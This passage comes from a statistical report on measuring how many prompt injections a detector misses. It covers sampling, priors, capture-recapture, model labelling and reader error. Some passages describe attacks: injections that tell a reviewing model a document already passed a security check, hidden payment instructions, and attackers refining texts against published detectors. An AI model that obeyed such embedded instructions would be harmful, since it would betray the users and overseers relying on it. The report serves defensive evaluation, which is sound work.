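The prior matters this much because a sample with no injections can rule out large numbers of misses but barely distinguishes between small ones. If the pile held 1,240 missed injections, the sample would contain none of them only 5% of the time. That figure rises to 79% with 100 missed injections, 95% with 20, and 100% with none. The prior therefore determines how probability is divided among the small numbers. The Jeffreys prior gives a 2% chance that elusion is below 0.1%, while a uniform prior, which treats every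 possible rate as equally likely, gives a 0.1% chance. If the sample had contained 40 injections, switching between the two priors would have changed the upper bound on misses by only about 1%.

Statisticians disagree about which prior to use when a sample contains no events. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, support the uniform prior, which gives almost exactly the same bound here as the exact method. Webber found the uniform prior too strong at very low prevalence and preferred the half prior. Brown and colleagues generally recommend the Jeffreys interval, but they consider its upper limit too small when there are no events and suggest using the exact limit instead.

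Their objection matters in the running example. Suppose the detector had missed 800 injections, so that its recall was just under 9.1%. A sample of 2,400 would contain none of them about 14% of the time, and each time the Jeffreys bound would lead the team to claim a recall above 9.1%. The method would therefore be wrong about 14% of the time, when it is supposed to be wrong at most 5% of the time. Webber's results don't settle this, since he tested only two-sided intervals and judged them by average coverage. He says that an exact method is necessary when someone needs a guaranteed minimum. A safety claim needs that guarantee, so the figure to report is the exact bound, 6.0%.

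Both priors give an even chance that more than half of the passed inputs contain an injection, which no security team believes. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a prior that reflects real knowledge when a sample contains no events, because supposedly neutral priors lead to conflicting results. It concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and warns that deliberately cautious figures can cause problems in later calculations.

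Suppose the team expects, from other evidence, that about one passed input in 10,000 contains an injection, and uses an exponential prior with that mean. After reading 2,400 inputs and finding no injection, it can say with 95% probability that recall is above 25%. Most of the increase from 6.0% comes from the prior, which would have put recall above 21% before anyone read any inputs. The 12,000 hours of reading added only four percentage points, so an outsider who doubts the one-in-10,000 assumption has no reason to accept the 25% figure.

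## Directing the sample to where misses are likely

A random sample of the passed inputs consists mostly of invoices and web pages that nobody would suspect. The team usually has some idea where misses are more likely. Its detector scored every input, a second detector may disagree with the first, and a language model can label all the passed inputs. Statistical methods can use these clues without biasing the estimate. The evidence for these methods comes from other fields, so it is an inference that they apply to missed injections. Each method also fails under conditions that are likely here.

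### Sampling by detector score

Some passed inputs scored just below the detector's threshold and others far below it. The team can divide the pile into strata by score and read a larger share of the high-scoring ones. It then corrects for the uneven sampling by weighting each injection it finds by the inverse of its chance of selection:

missed injections ≈ sum of 1/πᵢ over the injections found,

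where πᵢ is the chance that input i entered the sample. An injection from a stratum that the team read in full counts once, while one from a stratum of which it read 1% counts as a hundred. Over many samples the weighted total is right on average, as long as every input has some chance of selection. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes score-based strata for online platforms that have to report their recall. It points out that a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it.

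Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring passed inputs contain 15 of the 20 misses. The team reads all of them, plus a random 10,000 of the other 984,920. It finds the 15, and 95% of the time it finds none of the remaining five. In that case it estimates recall as 80/95, or 84%, close to the true 80%. A plain random sample of 20,000 passed inputs would take as long to read, but two times in three it would contain no misses and give an estimate of 100%.

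The targeted sample is much worse at providing a guarantee, though.

| | Targeted sample | Plain random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs read | 10,000 highest-scoring, 10,000 random from the rest | 20,000 random |
| Misses found | 15 | 0 |
| Estimated recall | 84% | 100% |
| Most misses the result allows (95% confidence) | 15 + 293 = 308 | 147 |
| Recall shown | above 20% | above 35% |

Targeting the high-scoring inputs improves the estimate, but reading them doesn't show how many injections the low-scoring inputs contain. Only the 10,000 inputs drawn at random from the low-scoring ones put an upper limit on that number, and halving that sample would double the limit. The plain sample needs some luck to show a recall of 35%, but it would still show more than 25% if it contained one miss.

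Even for the estimate alone, putting half of the reading into the top 10,000 is too much. The standard rule, called Neyman allocation, makes the sample from each stratum proportional to

N × √(p(1 − p)),

where N is the size of the stratum and p is the share of it that contains an injection. Here the rule assigns about 85% of the reading to the low-scoring inputs, which hold only a quarter of the misses but are almost a hundred times as numerous. The team can't work out this split in advance, because it doesn't know p. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider the rule generally infeasible for monitoring for this reason. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) describes the same circularity in importance sampling, where each item has its own chance of selection: the formula for the best chances contains the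 very figure that the tester wants to estimate.

In *Needle in a Haystack*, Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) avoid this problem by sampling in batches and using the labels from each batch to choose the next. Their guarantee holds only as the number of labels grows large. In the running example, many batches of low-scoring inputs would contain no injections, so their labels would provide little information for choosing the next batch.

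Reading the high-scoring inputs also turns up 15 real attacks that got past the detector, which the team can study and add to its planted tests. Because the detector missed at least these 15, its recall can't be above 84%. A random sample with no injections can't set an upper limit on recall.

### When the scores mislead

Score-based sampling has worked well where errors were uncommon but not extremely rare. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combined strata with unequal chances of selection and tested the method on six datasets. One was a proprietary set of 342,035 cases, on which the classifier was wrong 0.44% of the time. On that set, with 500 labels, their method's mean squared error was about a sixth of that of plain random sampling. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) measured how well a classifier found paragraphs about wages. Sampling equally from ten score bands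 cut the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. Most relevant paragraphs scored above 0.9, so the scores predicted relevance well. When scores are poor predictors, the method can do worse than random sampling. Importance sampling without strata did slightly worse on a breast cancer dataset.

These results concern the typical size of the error. They don't show whether a 95% confidence interval contains the true value 95% of the time, and for rare events it may not. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pro-Active Inference* on 142,404 card transactions, 223 of them fraudulent. They used about 3,560 labels per method to estimate the share of fraud. For three methods that used a model's predictions to choose which transactions to label, the intervals contained the true share only 63%, 65% and 82% of the time, compared with 92% for uniform random sampling.

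Wu and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the rarity of fraud, since even a uniform sample of that size would contain only about six fraudulent transactions. The model's errors may have made the problem worse. It gave 39 of the 223 fraudulent transactions a fraud probability below 1%, so the sampling methods were unlikely to choose them. If one was chosen, its large weight could raise both the estimate and the standard error. A sample with none of them could give an estimate that was too low and an interval that was too narrow, with no sign of a problem.

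The methods already had some protection against this. In the one that Wu and colleagues developed, the chance of choosing transaction i as the next to label is

q(i) = τ/N + (1 − τ) × u(i) / (sum of all u),

where N is the number of transactions still unlabelled, u(i) is the model's uncertainty about transaction i, and τ = 0.5. The first term is a floor that keeps each transaction's chance at no less than half of what uniform sampling would give it. The intervals were still far too narrow. Missed injections in the running example are nearly eighty times rarer than fraud was in this test.

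Injection detectors also seem prone to confident mistakes. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that the detectors it tested passed the attacks they missed with near-certainty. For two detectors in production use, missed attacks succeeded about as often as caught ones (39% to 44% of the time, compared with 37% to 46%). Since confident misses have low scores, the assumption that 15 of the 20 misses have high scores may be much too optimistic. If scores had no relation to misses, the top 10,000 passed inputs would contain an average of 0.2 injections, and reviewers who spent 50,000 hours reading them would probably find none.

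### Comparing two detectors

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many in a second catch have marks. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate how many items two searches both missed. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a related method to document review.

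Suppose the company's team runs a second detector on the same million inputs and checks everything it flags. The first detector found 80 injections. The second finds 60, including 50 that the first also found.

| | Second detector flags | Second detector passes |
|---|---|---|
| **First detector flags** | 50 | 30 |
| **First detector passes** | 10 | unknown |

The second detector caught 50 of the 80 injections that the first one caught, or 62.5%. If it catches the same share of all injections, its 60 catches are 62.5% of the total, which is therefore 96. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

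total ≈ (found by first × found by second) / found by both = 80 × 60 / 50 = 96.

This estimate implies that both detectors missed 30 × 10 / 50 = 6 injections and that the first detector's recall is 83%. The running example has 100 injections. Both detectors missed ten of them, and the first detector's true recall is 80%, so the estimate is close. A common refinement, the Chapman estimator, adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. It also gives 96 injections, with a 95% interval of about 89 to 102.

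Now suppose the inputs contain another 100 injections that neither detector can recognise, for example because they are in a language missing from both detectors' training data. The three known counts stay the same, so the estimate is still 96 and the interval still ends at 102. But the inputs now contain 200 injections, and the first detector's recall is 40%.

The estimate assumes that the detectors miss injections independently. *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023) expresses this assumption as an odds ratio of one, meaning that the second detector's odds of catching an injection are the same whether or not the first caught it. If the odds ratio is θ, both detectors missed 6θ injections.

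| Odds ratio θ | Missed by both | Total injections | First detector's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 96 | 83% |
| 5 | 30 | 120 | 67% |
| 18.3 | 110 | 200 | 40% |

The team's data fit every row equally well. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) show in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that this is a general problem. Every capture-recapture estimate needs an assumption that links the items somebody found to those nobody found, and the data can't test it. A third detector doesn't remove the problem, because the usual model can then allow for dependence between each pair of detectors but still has to assume that there is no further interaction among all three. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues conclude that researchers who can't justify such an assumption for their data should not publish an estimate.

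Independence is hard to justify for injection detectors because some injections are harder to catch than others. Suppose there are 100 crude injections, of which each detector catches 90%, and 100 subtle ones, of which each catches 10%. Even if the detectors err independently within each group, each catches 100 injections in total, and 82 of these are caught by both. The formula then gives an estimated total of 122 injections instead of 200. When the same injections are hard for both detectors, the estimated total is too low and the estimated recall is too high.

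AI systems also tend to share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they often chose the same wrong answer, and that this was more common among accurate models. In *PROBE* (2026), Paina, Müller and colleagues had ten models look for bugs in 20 software projects. All ten reported similar types of bug, and none found more than 21% of the 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers later fixed. Among bugs of the same type, repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Luna typically overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. A team that treated two such runs as independent searches would wrongly conclude that few bugs were left.

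The assumption is more plausible when the two searches work differently. *Use of the capture-recapture technique* compared a database search and a hand search for articles in the journal *Diabetic Medicine*, and estimated that the two had together missed about two articles out of 160. For injections, the team could pair a text classifier with a tool that looks for hidden text in the original files. It could also use planted injections to measure how much the two searches' misses depend on each other, though the result might not hold for real injections. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that such a test must give both safeguards the same prompts, because attacking each one separately measures something different.

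A random sample is the only second search that is certain to be independent of the detector. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, call it an "anchor stream". They used one to estimate how many breast cancer patients in Atlanta had a recurrence, combining hospital reports with a review of 200 randomly chosen patients. In its simplest form, their estimate is

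total ≈ cases found by the first search + (new cases in the random sample) / ψ,

where ψ is the share of the population in the sample. For an injection detector, this is the 80 it caught plus the scaled-up result of an elusion sample. Making capture-recapture safe therefore turns it back into the method that required 132,000 inputs.

A second detector is still worth running, because each new injection it finds is a proven miss by the first. In this example it finds ten, so the first detector's recall is at most 80/90, or 89%, whether or not the two detectors' misses are independent.

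### Labelling everything with a model

A language model could label all 994,920 passed inputs, but its labels would contain errors. Prediction-powered inference corrects for them with a small random sample that people have also labelled, called the trusted sample here. The estimate is

elusion ≈ (average model label in the whole pile) + (average of human label minus model label in the trusted sample),

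where a label is 1 for an injection and 0 for a clean input. The second term measures the model's average error, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the model is.

Suppose that the model labels 1,015 of the passed inputs as injections. Of these, 15 are real injections, out of the 20 that the detector missed, and the other 1,000 are false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. People then read a trusted sample of 2,400 inputs. About 95% of the time, the sample contains no injections. In that case, the correction depends only on how many of the model's false alarms are in the sample, and each of them lowers the estimate by about 415.

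| False alarms in the trusted sample | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,015 | 7% |
| 1 | 600 | 12% |
| 2 | 186 | 30% |
| 3 | −229 | Impossible |

The standard error is about 645 misses, compared with 91 for the same 2,400 inputs without the model. The model makes the estimate worse because its 1,000 false alarms add far more noise than its 15 correct finds remove. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, reports a milder case from a study of deforestation, where a deliberately weak model raised the number of trusted labels needed for a result from 35 to 40.

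A later version, PPI++, multiplies the model's contribution by a weight between the two extremes of ignoring it and trusting it fully. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, give the formula as

weight = covariance(human labels, model labels) / [(1 + n/N) × variance(model labels)],

where n is the size of the trusted sample and N the number of inputs that only the model labelled. If the trusted sample contains no injections, every human label is zero. The covariance is then zero, and so is the weight. PPI++ discards all the model's labels and estimates that there are no misses, just as the plain sample would. The only valid guarantee is still a recall above 6%, so in this case the model's work adds nothing.

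If the sample contains an injection that the model also flagged, the weight jumps to about 0.4, although the best value is about 0.015. Mani and colleagues argue that a sample too small to estimate the average may also be too small to assess the model's labels reliably. They show that PPI++ can do worse than an estimate that ignores the model, and that using the same labels both to set the weight and to make the estimate tends to give intervals that are too narrow.

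Even with the best weight, the team would have to read almost as many inputs. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of trusted labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between human and model labels. For very rare items, R² is roughly the model's recall multiplied by its precision. Here that is 75% × 1.5%, or 1.1%, so the team would read about 27 fewer of its 2,400 inputs.

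It is better to have people check all 1,015 inputs the model flagged, which takes about 5,000 hours at most. That confirms 15 misses and removes the false alarms. But the model's labels then only pick out a small group to read in full, as detector scores do. The estimate of misses among the inputs the model didn't flag still depends on the 2,400 random inputs, which still show only that recall is above about 6%.

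### Estimating rare failures of a model

A separate line of research estimates how often a language model produces a harmful output when the chance is too small to measure by running the model repeatedly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims at probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Its method, multilevel splitting, breaks the rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities:

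P(event) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × … × P(event given last level).

If there are six steps, each with a probability of one in ten, the event has a probability of one in a million. A thousand trials at each step, 6,000 in total, are enough to estimate this, while direct sampling would need a million trials on average to see the event once. According to the paper, estimates for rare events can be too high because the model's internal activations are not truly independent.

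*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea. The method generates many outputs in parallel and periodically shifts effort to the unfinished ones that look most likely to end in the rare event. In tests on safety-related tasks, it was more efficient and reliable than direct sampling, and it required no extra training. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead measures how likely each of many prompts is to produce the behaviour, then extrapolates from the most dangerous ones to forecast the risk across a much larger number of prompts.

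These methods can't replace an elusion sample, because they require the tester to generate examples at will and recognise failures quickly. The company can't get more injections from attackers like the ones it missed, and checking one passed input takes a person five hours. Some methods also need a failure to start from. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that two earlier techniques, when applied directly to a yes-or-no event, depend on samples in which the event has already happened.

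They may be more useful for planted tests, although this too is an inference. A program can generate any number of variants of a known injection, and the team knows that each one is an attack. To show directly that the detector misses fewer than one variant in a million, the team would need to test about three million variants and find no misses. With multilevel splitting, it could instead keep the variants with the lowest detector scores, alter them slightly, keep the lowest-scoring of those, and continue until the detector misses some. This would give a miss rate for the program's variants, which might differ greatly from the rate for attacks written by real attackers.

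## Errors by the people and models that label the sample

Readers, whether people or models, miss some injections and mistake some clean inputs for injections. The sample sizes so far don't account for these errors. A reader's sensitivity is the share of injections it recognises, and its specificity is the share of clean inputs it labels clean.

By the rule of three, the team in the running example has to read 149,000 passed inputs to show a recall of 80%. About three of these contain an injection. A reader with a specificity of 99.9% wrongly flags one clean input in 1,000, or 149 in this sample. The team then counts 152 injections, scales them up to 1,015 misses, and estimates a recall of 7%. The estimate would still be about 7% if the detector had missed nothing.

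Overlooked injections make the detector look better than it is. If the reader overlooks a quarter of injections, the team has to read 149,000 / 0.75, or about 199,000 inputs, to support the same claim. If the team reads 2,400 inputs, as is customary in legal work, and finds no injections, the same rate of oversight lowers the guaranteed recall from 6.0% to 4.6%.

Dividing by 0.75 assumes that the reader has the same chance of noticing every injection. If the reader always overlooks one kind, such as instructions in a language they can't read, a larger sample doesn't help, because it only puts an upper bound on the number of injections that the reader can recognise.

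### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Their standard solution, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, works backwards from the share of positive results. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in two steps. If π is the true share of injections in the pile, Se the reader's sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the reader flags a share

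p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π).

Solving for π gives

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

With a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 99.9%, the reader flags an average of 151 of the 149,000 inputs, of which only about two are real injections. From that average, the formula gives the correct elusion of 0.002%. But the number of false finds varies by chance, typically by about 12 either way, so the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 110 misses, when the true number is 20. About four times in ten, the reader flags fewer than 149 inputs and the formula gives a negative number of misses.

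Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) note in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that negative estimates are common. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected the error rates that a model assigned to film recommendations, and three of the four results fell below zero because specificity was estimated from only three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces any negative estimate with zero. Doing the same for an injection detector would mean reporting a recall of 100% about four times in ten.

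So far the calculation also assumes that the team knows the reader's error rates exactly. Edwards and colleagues give the variance when it has to estimate them:

[p(1 − p)/n + Se(1 − Se)π²/m + Sp(1 − Sp)(1 − π)²/r] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where n is the size of the sample, m the number of known injections used to measure sensitivity, and r the number of known clean inputs used to measure specificity. Suppose that the team tests its reader on 100 injections and 10,000 clean inputs. Uncertainty about sensitivity then adds an error of about one miss, because it is multiplied by the tiny π. Uncertainty about specificity adds an error of about 420. Reading those 10,000 inputs would take 50,000 hours, and the team would somehow have to know beforehand that they were clean.

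An HIV survey that Edwards and colleagues use as an example shows how much a corrected prevalence can depend on a single test result. In the survey, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive. The specificity came from a separate study in which one of 32 uninfected women tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. It would have been 5.7% if none of the 32 had tested positive and −1% if two had.

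The same difficulty affected early surveys of coronavirus infection. In Santa Clara County, California, 1.5% of a sample tested positive for antibodies, and the researchers estimated the true rate at 0.7% to 1.8%. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) widened this interval to 0.3% to 2.4%, mainly by allowing the test's error rates to differ between laboratories. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, warn that estimates for rare diseases are highly sensitive to uncertainty about these error rates. Even an infection rate of 1% is about 500 times the elusion in the running example.

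*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the correction for language models that grade other models' answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, advises first checking that the denominator, Se + Sp − 1, isn't too small. The company's reader would pass this check with a value of 0.749, but the check doesn't detect the team's actual problem, which is that the rate of false finds is about 50 times the rate of real injections.

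Fiedler also warns, more relevantly here, that error rates measured in one setting may not hold in another. When the model Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, it scored 0.38 on this measure for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Likewise, a reader who rarely flags clean invoices may flag many clean security articles. If the true rate of false finds is 1.2 in 1,000 and the team corrects for 1.0, the difference alone adds about 266 misses that never happened to the estimate.

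### How people read for rare things

Even a careful reader would have trouble staying alert because injections are so rare. A person who spends five hours on each input and works 2,000 hours a year reads 400 inputs a year. If about one in 50,000 passed inputs contains an injection, that person would come across an injection roughly every 124 years.

Lawyers often disagree about which documents are relevant, even though these are much easier to find than hidden injections. Grossman and Cormack report that when two competent teams review the same documents, each team marks at most about 70% of the documents that the other marks as relevant. In two studies they cite, human reviewers found an average of 59% of the relevant documents in one and 50% in the other. Labelers would probably disagree less about injections, since relevance is more a matter of opinion than whether a hidden line orders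 a payment.

A high rate of agreement doesn't show that readers are finding everything. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people independently looked for defects in 80 test conversations that a program had generated with an agent that takes food orders. They agreed on 72 of the 80, or 90%, mainly because most conversations had no defect for either to find. One flagged 15 conversations and the other nine, but both flagged only eight of the same conversations. In seven of the eight disagreements, one of them had missed a real defect.

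In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images overlooked targets far more often when few images contained one. In later experiments, rarity alone raised the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity made people much more reluctant to say that a target was present, but didn't reliably change their ability to tell targets from other objects.

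Data on rarer targets come from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game whose players searched X-rayed bags for 78 kinds of illegal item. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players found 92% of items when their kind appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% when it appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reader with a sensitivity of 27% would have to read about 550,000 inputs, more than half of those the detector passed, to show a recall of 80%.

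These results come from people searching pictures, usually for seconds at a time, so applying them to injections is an inference. Most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined had targets in 2% to 5% of images, and few went below 1%. The smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which may indicate publication bias. The shift was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right, and a reader of passed inputs gets no such feedback. However, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to lapses of attention, which are unlikely to be rarer in a document that takes five hours to read.

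### Models as readers

People would need 745,000 hours to read 149,000 inputs, so a language model has to do most of the reading. The model passes suspicious inputs to people, who can remove its false positives. But people never see the injections that the model misses, so the sensitivity of the sample's labels can't be higher than the model's.

The model is in effect a second detector and may miss the same injections as the first, so its overall sensitivity can be misleading. Suppose that, in the running example, the model recognises 76 of the 80 injections that the detector caught but only four of the 20 that the detector missed. Its sensitivity is then 80% overall but only 20% for the injections in the passed pile. If it reads 149,000 passed inputs and finds no injections, a team that assumes a sensitivity of 80% will claim a recall above 76%. With the correct figure of 20%, the team could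 claim only a recall above 44%.

The team can partly check for this with its planted tests. If the detector misses 600 of 3,000 planted injections, the team should measure the model's sensitivity on those 600. The model has to read them in full-length inputs, because dilution can make it miss more. The result applies only to the kinds of injection the team planted.

An injection in the sample can also target the model that reviews it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 37 papers on attacks, including seven on attacks against models acting as evaluators or reviewers. An attacker could write in the injection that the document has already passed a security check. The LongPIBench attacks worked in a similar way and often changed GPT-5.6's verdict on a document. Removing the reviewing model's tools keeps an injection from doing harm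 through them, but the injection could still lead the model to label the document "clean".

The way a team records the model's output can also cause errors. Zhang and colleagues studied a system in which a model judged each conversation with the ordering agent. In 220 conversations, the model noted a suspected bug 125 times, but the system's pass-or-fail check failed none of the conversations because nobody had connected it to the model's judgements. In an earlier batch of 100, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the check again flagged nothing. A team that counted only final verdicts would have concluded that the model had found no problems.

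### What counts as an injection

Two readers can notice the same passage and still label it differently. A coding agent asked to set up a project is supposed to follow the instructions in the project's configuration files. Wang, Li and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks, because the user has authorised the agent to base some of its decisions on what it reads. They argue that existing benchmarks mostly use tasks that the user's prompt specifies in full, which favours defences that suppress or reject all other instructions, including legitimate ones. They tested eight defences on a benchmark of five context-dependent tasks, and none combined high trustworthiness, usefulness and speed.

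A person or model that labels every embedded instruction as an injection will mislabel legitimate ones. The line "run install.sh first" may be a normal step in a file that the user told the agent to follow, or an attack in a file that a stranger has altered. Labelers often can't tell which from the input alone, so the team has to store the user's request and the source of the text with each input.

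Labelers may disagree about some cases even when they have all the facts. Khodayari and colleagues counted text that site owners had added to keep AI crawlers away, which is an instruction to an AI system but arguably not an attack. Suppose that 200 of the company's inputs contain such notices, and that the detector flagged 20 of them and passed 180. Recall is 80 / 100, or 80%, if the notices don't count as attacks, and 100 / 300, or 33%, if they do. Counting them also makes elusion ten times as high.

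The team should therefore write its definition before anyone reads the sample. Otherwise, a company defending a result can decide afterwards that an inconvenient find was not an injection. Readers can label attacks, site owners' notices, legitimate instructions and quoted examples separately, so that the team can report recall under both a narrow and a broad definition.

### Reducing the errors

False finds are the easier problem because a second expert can check them all. The first reader can point the expert to the suspected passage, and even reading all 152 flagged inputs in full would take only 760 hours. If the expert wrongly confirmed one false find in 100, one or two would remain. That is still a lot compared with two or three real injections, so anything the expert confirms is worth checking again.

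The expert should not know who flagged a passage or why. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form showed people the model's verdict, which pulls their answers towards it. As in the Broiler Chicken order, the team can mix the flagged passages with ones that nobody flagged and hide which are which. This makes the expert's judgement more independent, but it can't recover an injection that the first reader overlooked.

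Having two people read every input is less clearly an improvement. If each has a sensitivity of 75% and their errors are independent, together they recognise 94% of injections. The team then needs a sample of about 159,000 inputs, but that takes 318,000 readings, compared with 199,000 for a single reader. The two readers' errors are also unlikely to be independent, since some injections are hard for everyone. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that a second searcher reduced the effect of rarity in some studies of image searches but not in others.

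Grossman and Cormack suggest settling disputed judgements of relevance by a majority vote of three or more reviewers, though they say this is rarely done. Three independent readers with the error rates above would produce less than one false find in 149,000 inputs. But the majority would recognise only 84% of injections, and labelling would cost three times as much as with one reader.

Adding known injections to the reading queue addresses the effect of rarity. Becker and colleagues tested this with people looking for a letter T among Ls. Of 250 displays, 10% contained a T. The researchers added 50 more displays that all contained one, and told people after each of these where the T was. People then found more of the Ts in the original displays. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the share found rose from 68% to 76%.

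The improvement depended on which targets the researchers added. When people searched for both Ts and Os but every added display contained a T, they found no more Os than before. Eye tracking suggested that the added targets drew people's gaze towards similar shapes. By analogy, a reader who regularly sees planted payment scams may get better at spotting those but not new kinds of attack, which the elusion sample is supposed to find. Adding known targets may also cause more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier set of seven remedies, of which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase.

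The team can also use planted injections to measure the reader's sensitivity. If the reader finds 225 of 300, the estimated sensitivity is about 75%, with a 95% interval of 70% to 80%. If the team plans for the lower end, it would need to read about 213,000 passed inputs instead of 199,000.

The team can also label inputs by what an agent does with them. It gives each sampled input to an agent in a sandbox, along with the original request, and checks whether the agent takes an action that the request doesn't justify. People are much less likely to disagree about a forbidden payment than about a suspicious sentence. But this method misses injections that the agent ignores, so the team needs a larger sample. If the agent obeyed only 48% of injections, as GPT-4.1-mini did with one type of AgentDojo attack, the team would need about 310,000 inputs. At Claude Haiku 3's rate of 6%, it would need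 2.5 million, more than the whole pile. The method also misses an injection that takes effect only with a different request or in a later session. It is more useful for confirming a find, because a passage that the agent obeys clearly works as an instruction, though one that it ignores could still be harmful.

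## Attackers who adapt to the detector

In a lawsuit, the documents already exist when the review begins, and nobody rewrites them after learning what the software missed. A random sample therefore describes the whole collection, which is all the court asks about. A company that screens inputs also wants to know how many attacks its detector will miss next month. An elusion sample of last month's inputs is valid for those inputs however clever the attackers were, but applying the result to next month assumes that future attacks will resemble past ones. Attackers whose attempts are blocked have a reason to change their methods, which can make that assumption false.

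### Average, lowest and adaptive recall

Recall depends on the attacks as much as on the detector. If family k makes up a share wₖ of all attacks and the detector catches a share rₖ of that family, then

recall = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Suppose that the 100 injections in the running example come from three families, and that the attackers change their habits the following month.

| Family | Detector's recall | Injections this month | Caught | Injections next month | Caught |
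|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60 | 57 | 20 | 19 |
| B | 70% | 30 | 21 | 30 | 21 |
| C | 20% | 10 | 2 | 50 | 10 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **80** | **100** | **50** |

Recall falls from 80% to 50% even though the detector hasn't changed, because the 80% is an average over the attacks that happened to arrive. If every attacker switched to family C, which has the lowest recall of any known family, average recall would fall to 20%. An attacker could also test new texts against the detector and revise them until one passes. Recall against that attacker can't be above 20%, since family C is always available, and it may be close to zero.

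The gap between average and worst-case attack success can be large for agents too. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that injections against GPT-5.2 in the OpenClaw harness succeeded 65% of the time overall and 88% in the worst category.

The family with the lowest measured recall may rank last only by chance. If the detector's true recall is 80% for each of ten families and the team plants 30 injections from each, the lowest of the ten results will average about 68%. The team should test the worst family again with new injections before reporting a figure for it.

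### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can send many injections needs only one to pass. If the detector catches each attempt with probability R, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − Rⁿ.

| Recall | Chance that one of 20 passes | Chance that one of 100 passes | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | almost 100% | 4 |
| 95% | 64% | 99% | 14 |
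| 99% | 18% | 63% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 2% | 10% | 693 |

The detector needs a recall of about 99.74% to keep the chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through below 5%. To show that it has this recall, it would have to catch about 1,170 independent planted injections without a miss.

An injection that gets past the detector succeeds only if the agent obeys it. If the agent obeys a share a of the injections it reads, each attempt succeeds with probability (1 − R) × a, where R is the detector's recall. With a recall of 95% and 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 38% if the agent obeys 48% of injections and 6% if it obeys 6% of them.

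Failed attempts also expose the attacker. At a recall of 95%, the detector flags an average of 19 attempts before it misses one. If the company blocks a sender after three flags, the attacker's chance of getting anything past the detector falls from 64% to 14%. Blocking works only if the company can tell that the attempts come from the same attacker. It does nothing against someone who practises on their own copy of the detector, which is easy when the developer has published the model, as with Prompt Guard and PIGuard.

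### Attempts that are not independent

A text classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so sending one injection 20 times is no more likely to succeed than sending it once. Sending 20 variants of one method is not much better for the attacker. Suppose the detector always recognises 95% of methods and never recognises the other 5%. An attacker who picks one method at random and sticks to it has a 5% chance of getting through in 20 attempts, compared with 64% if each attempt had an independent 5% chance.

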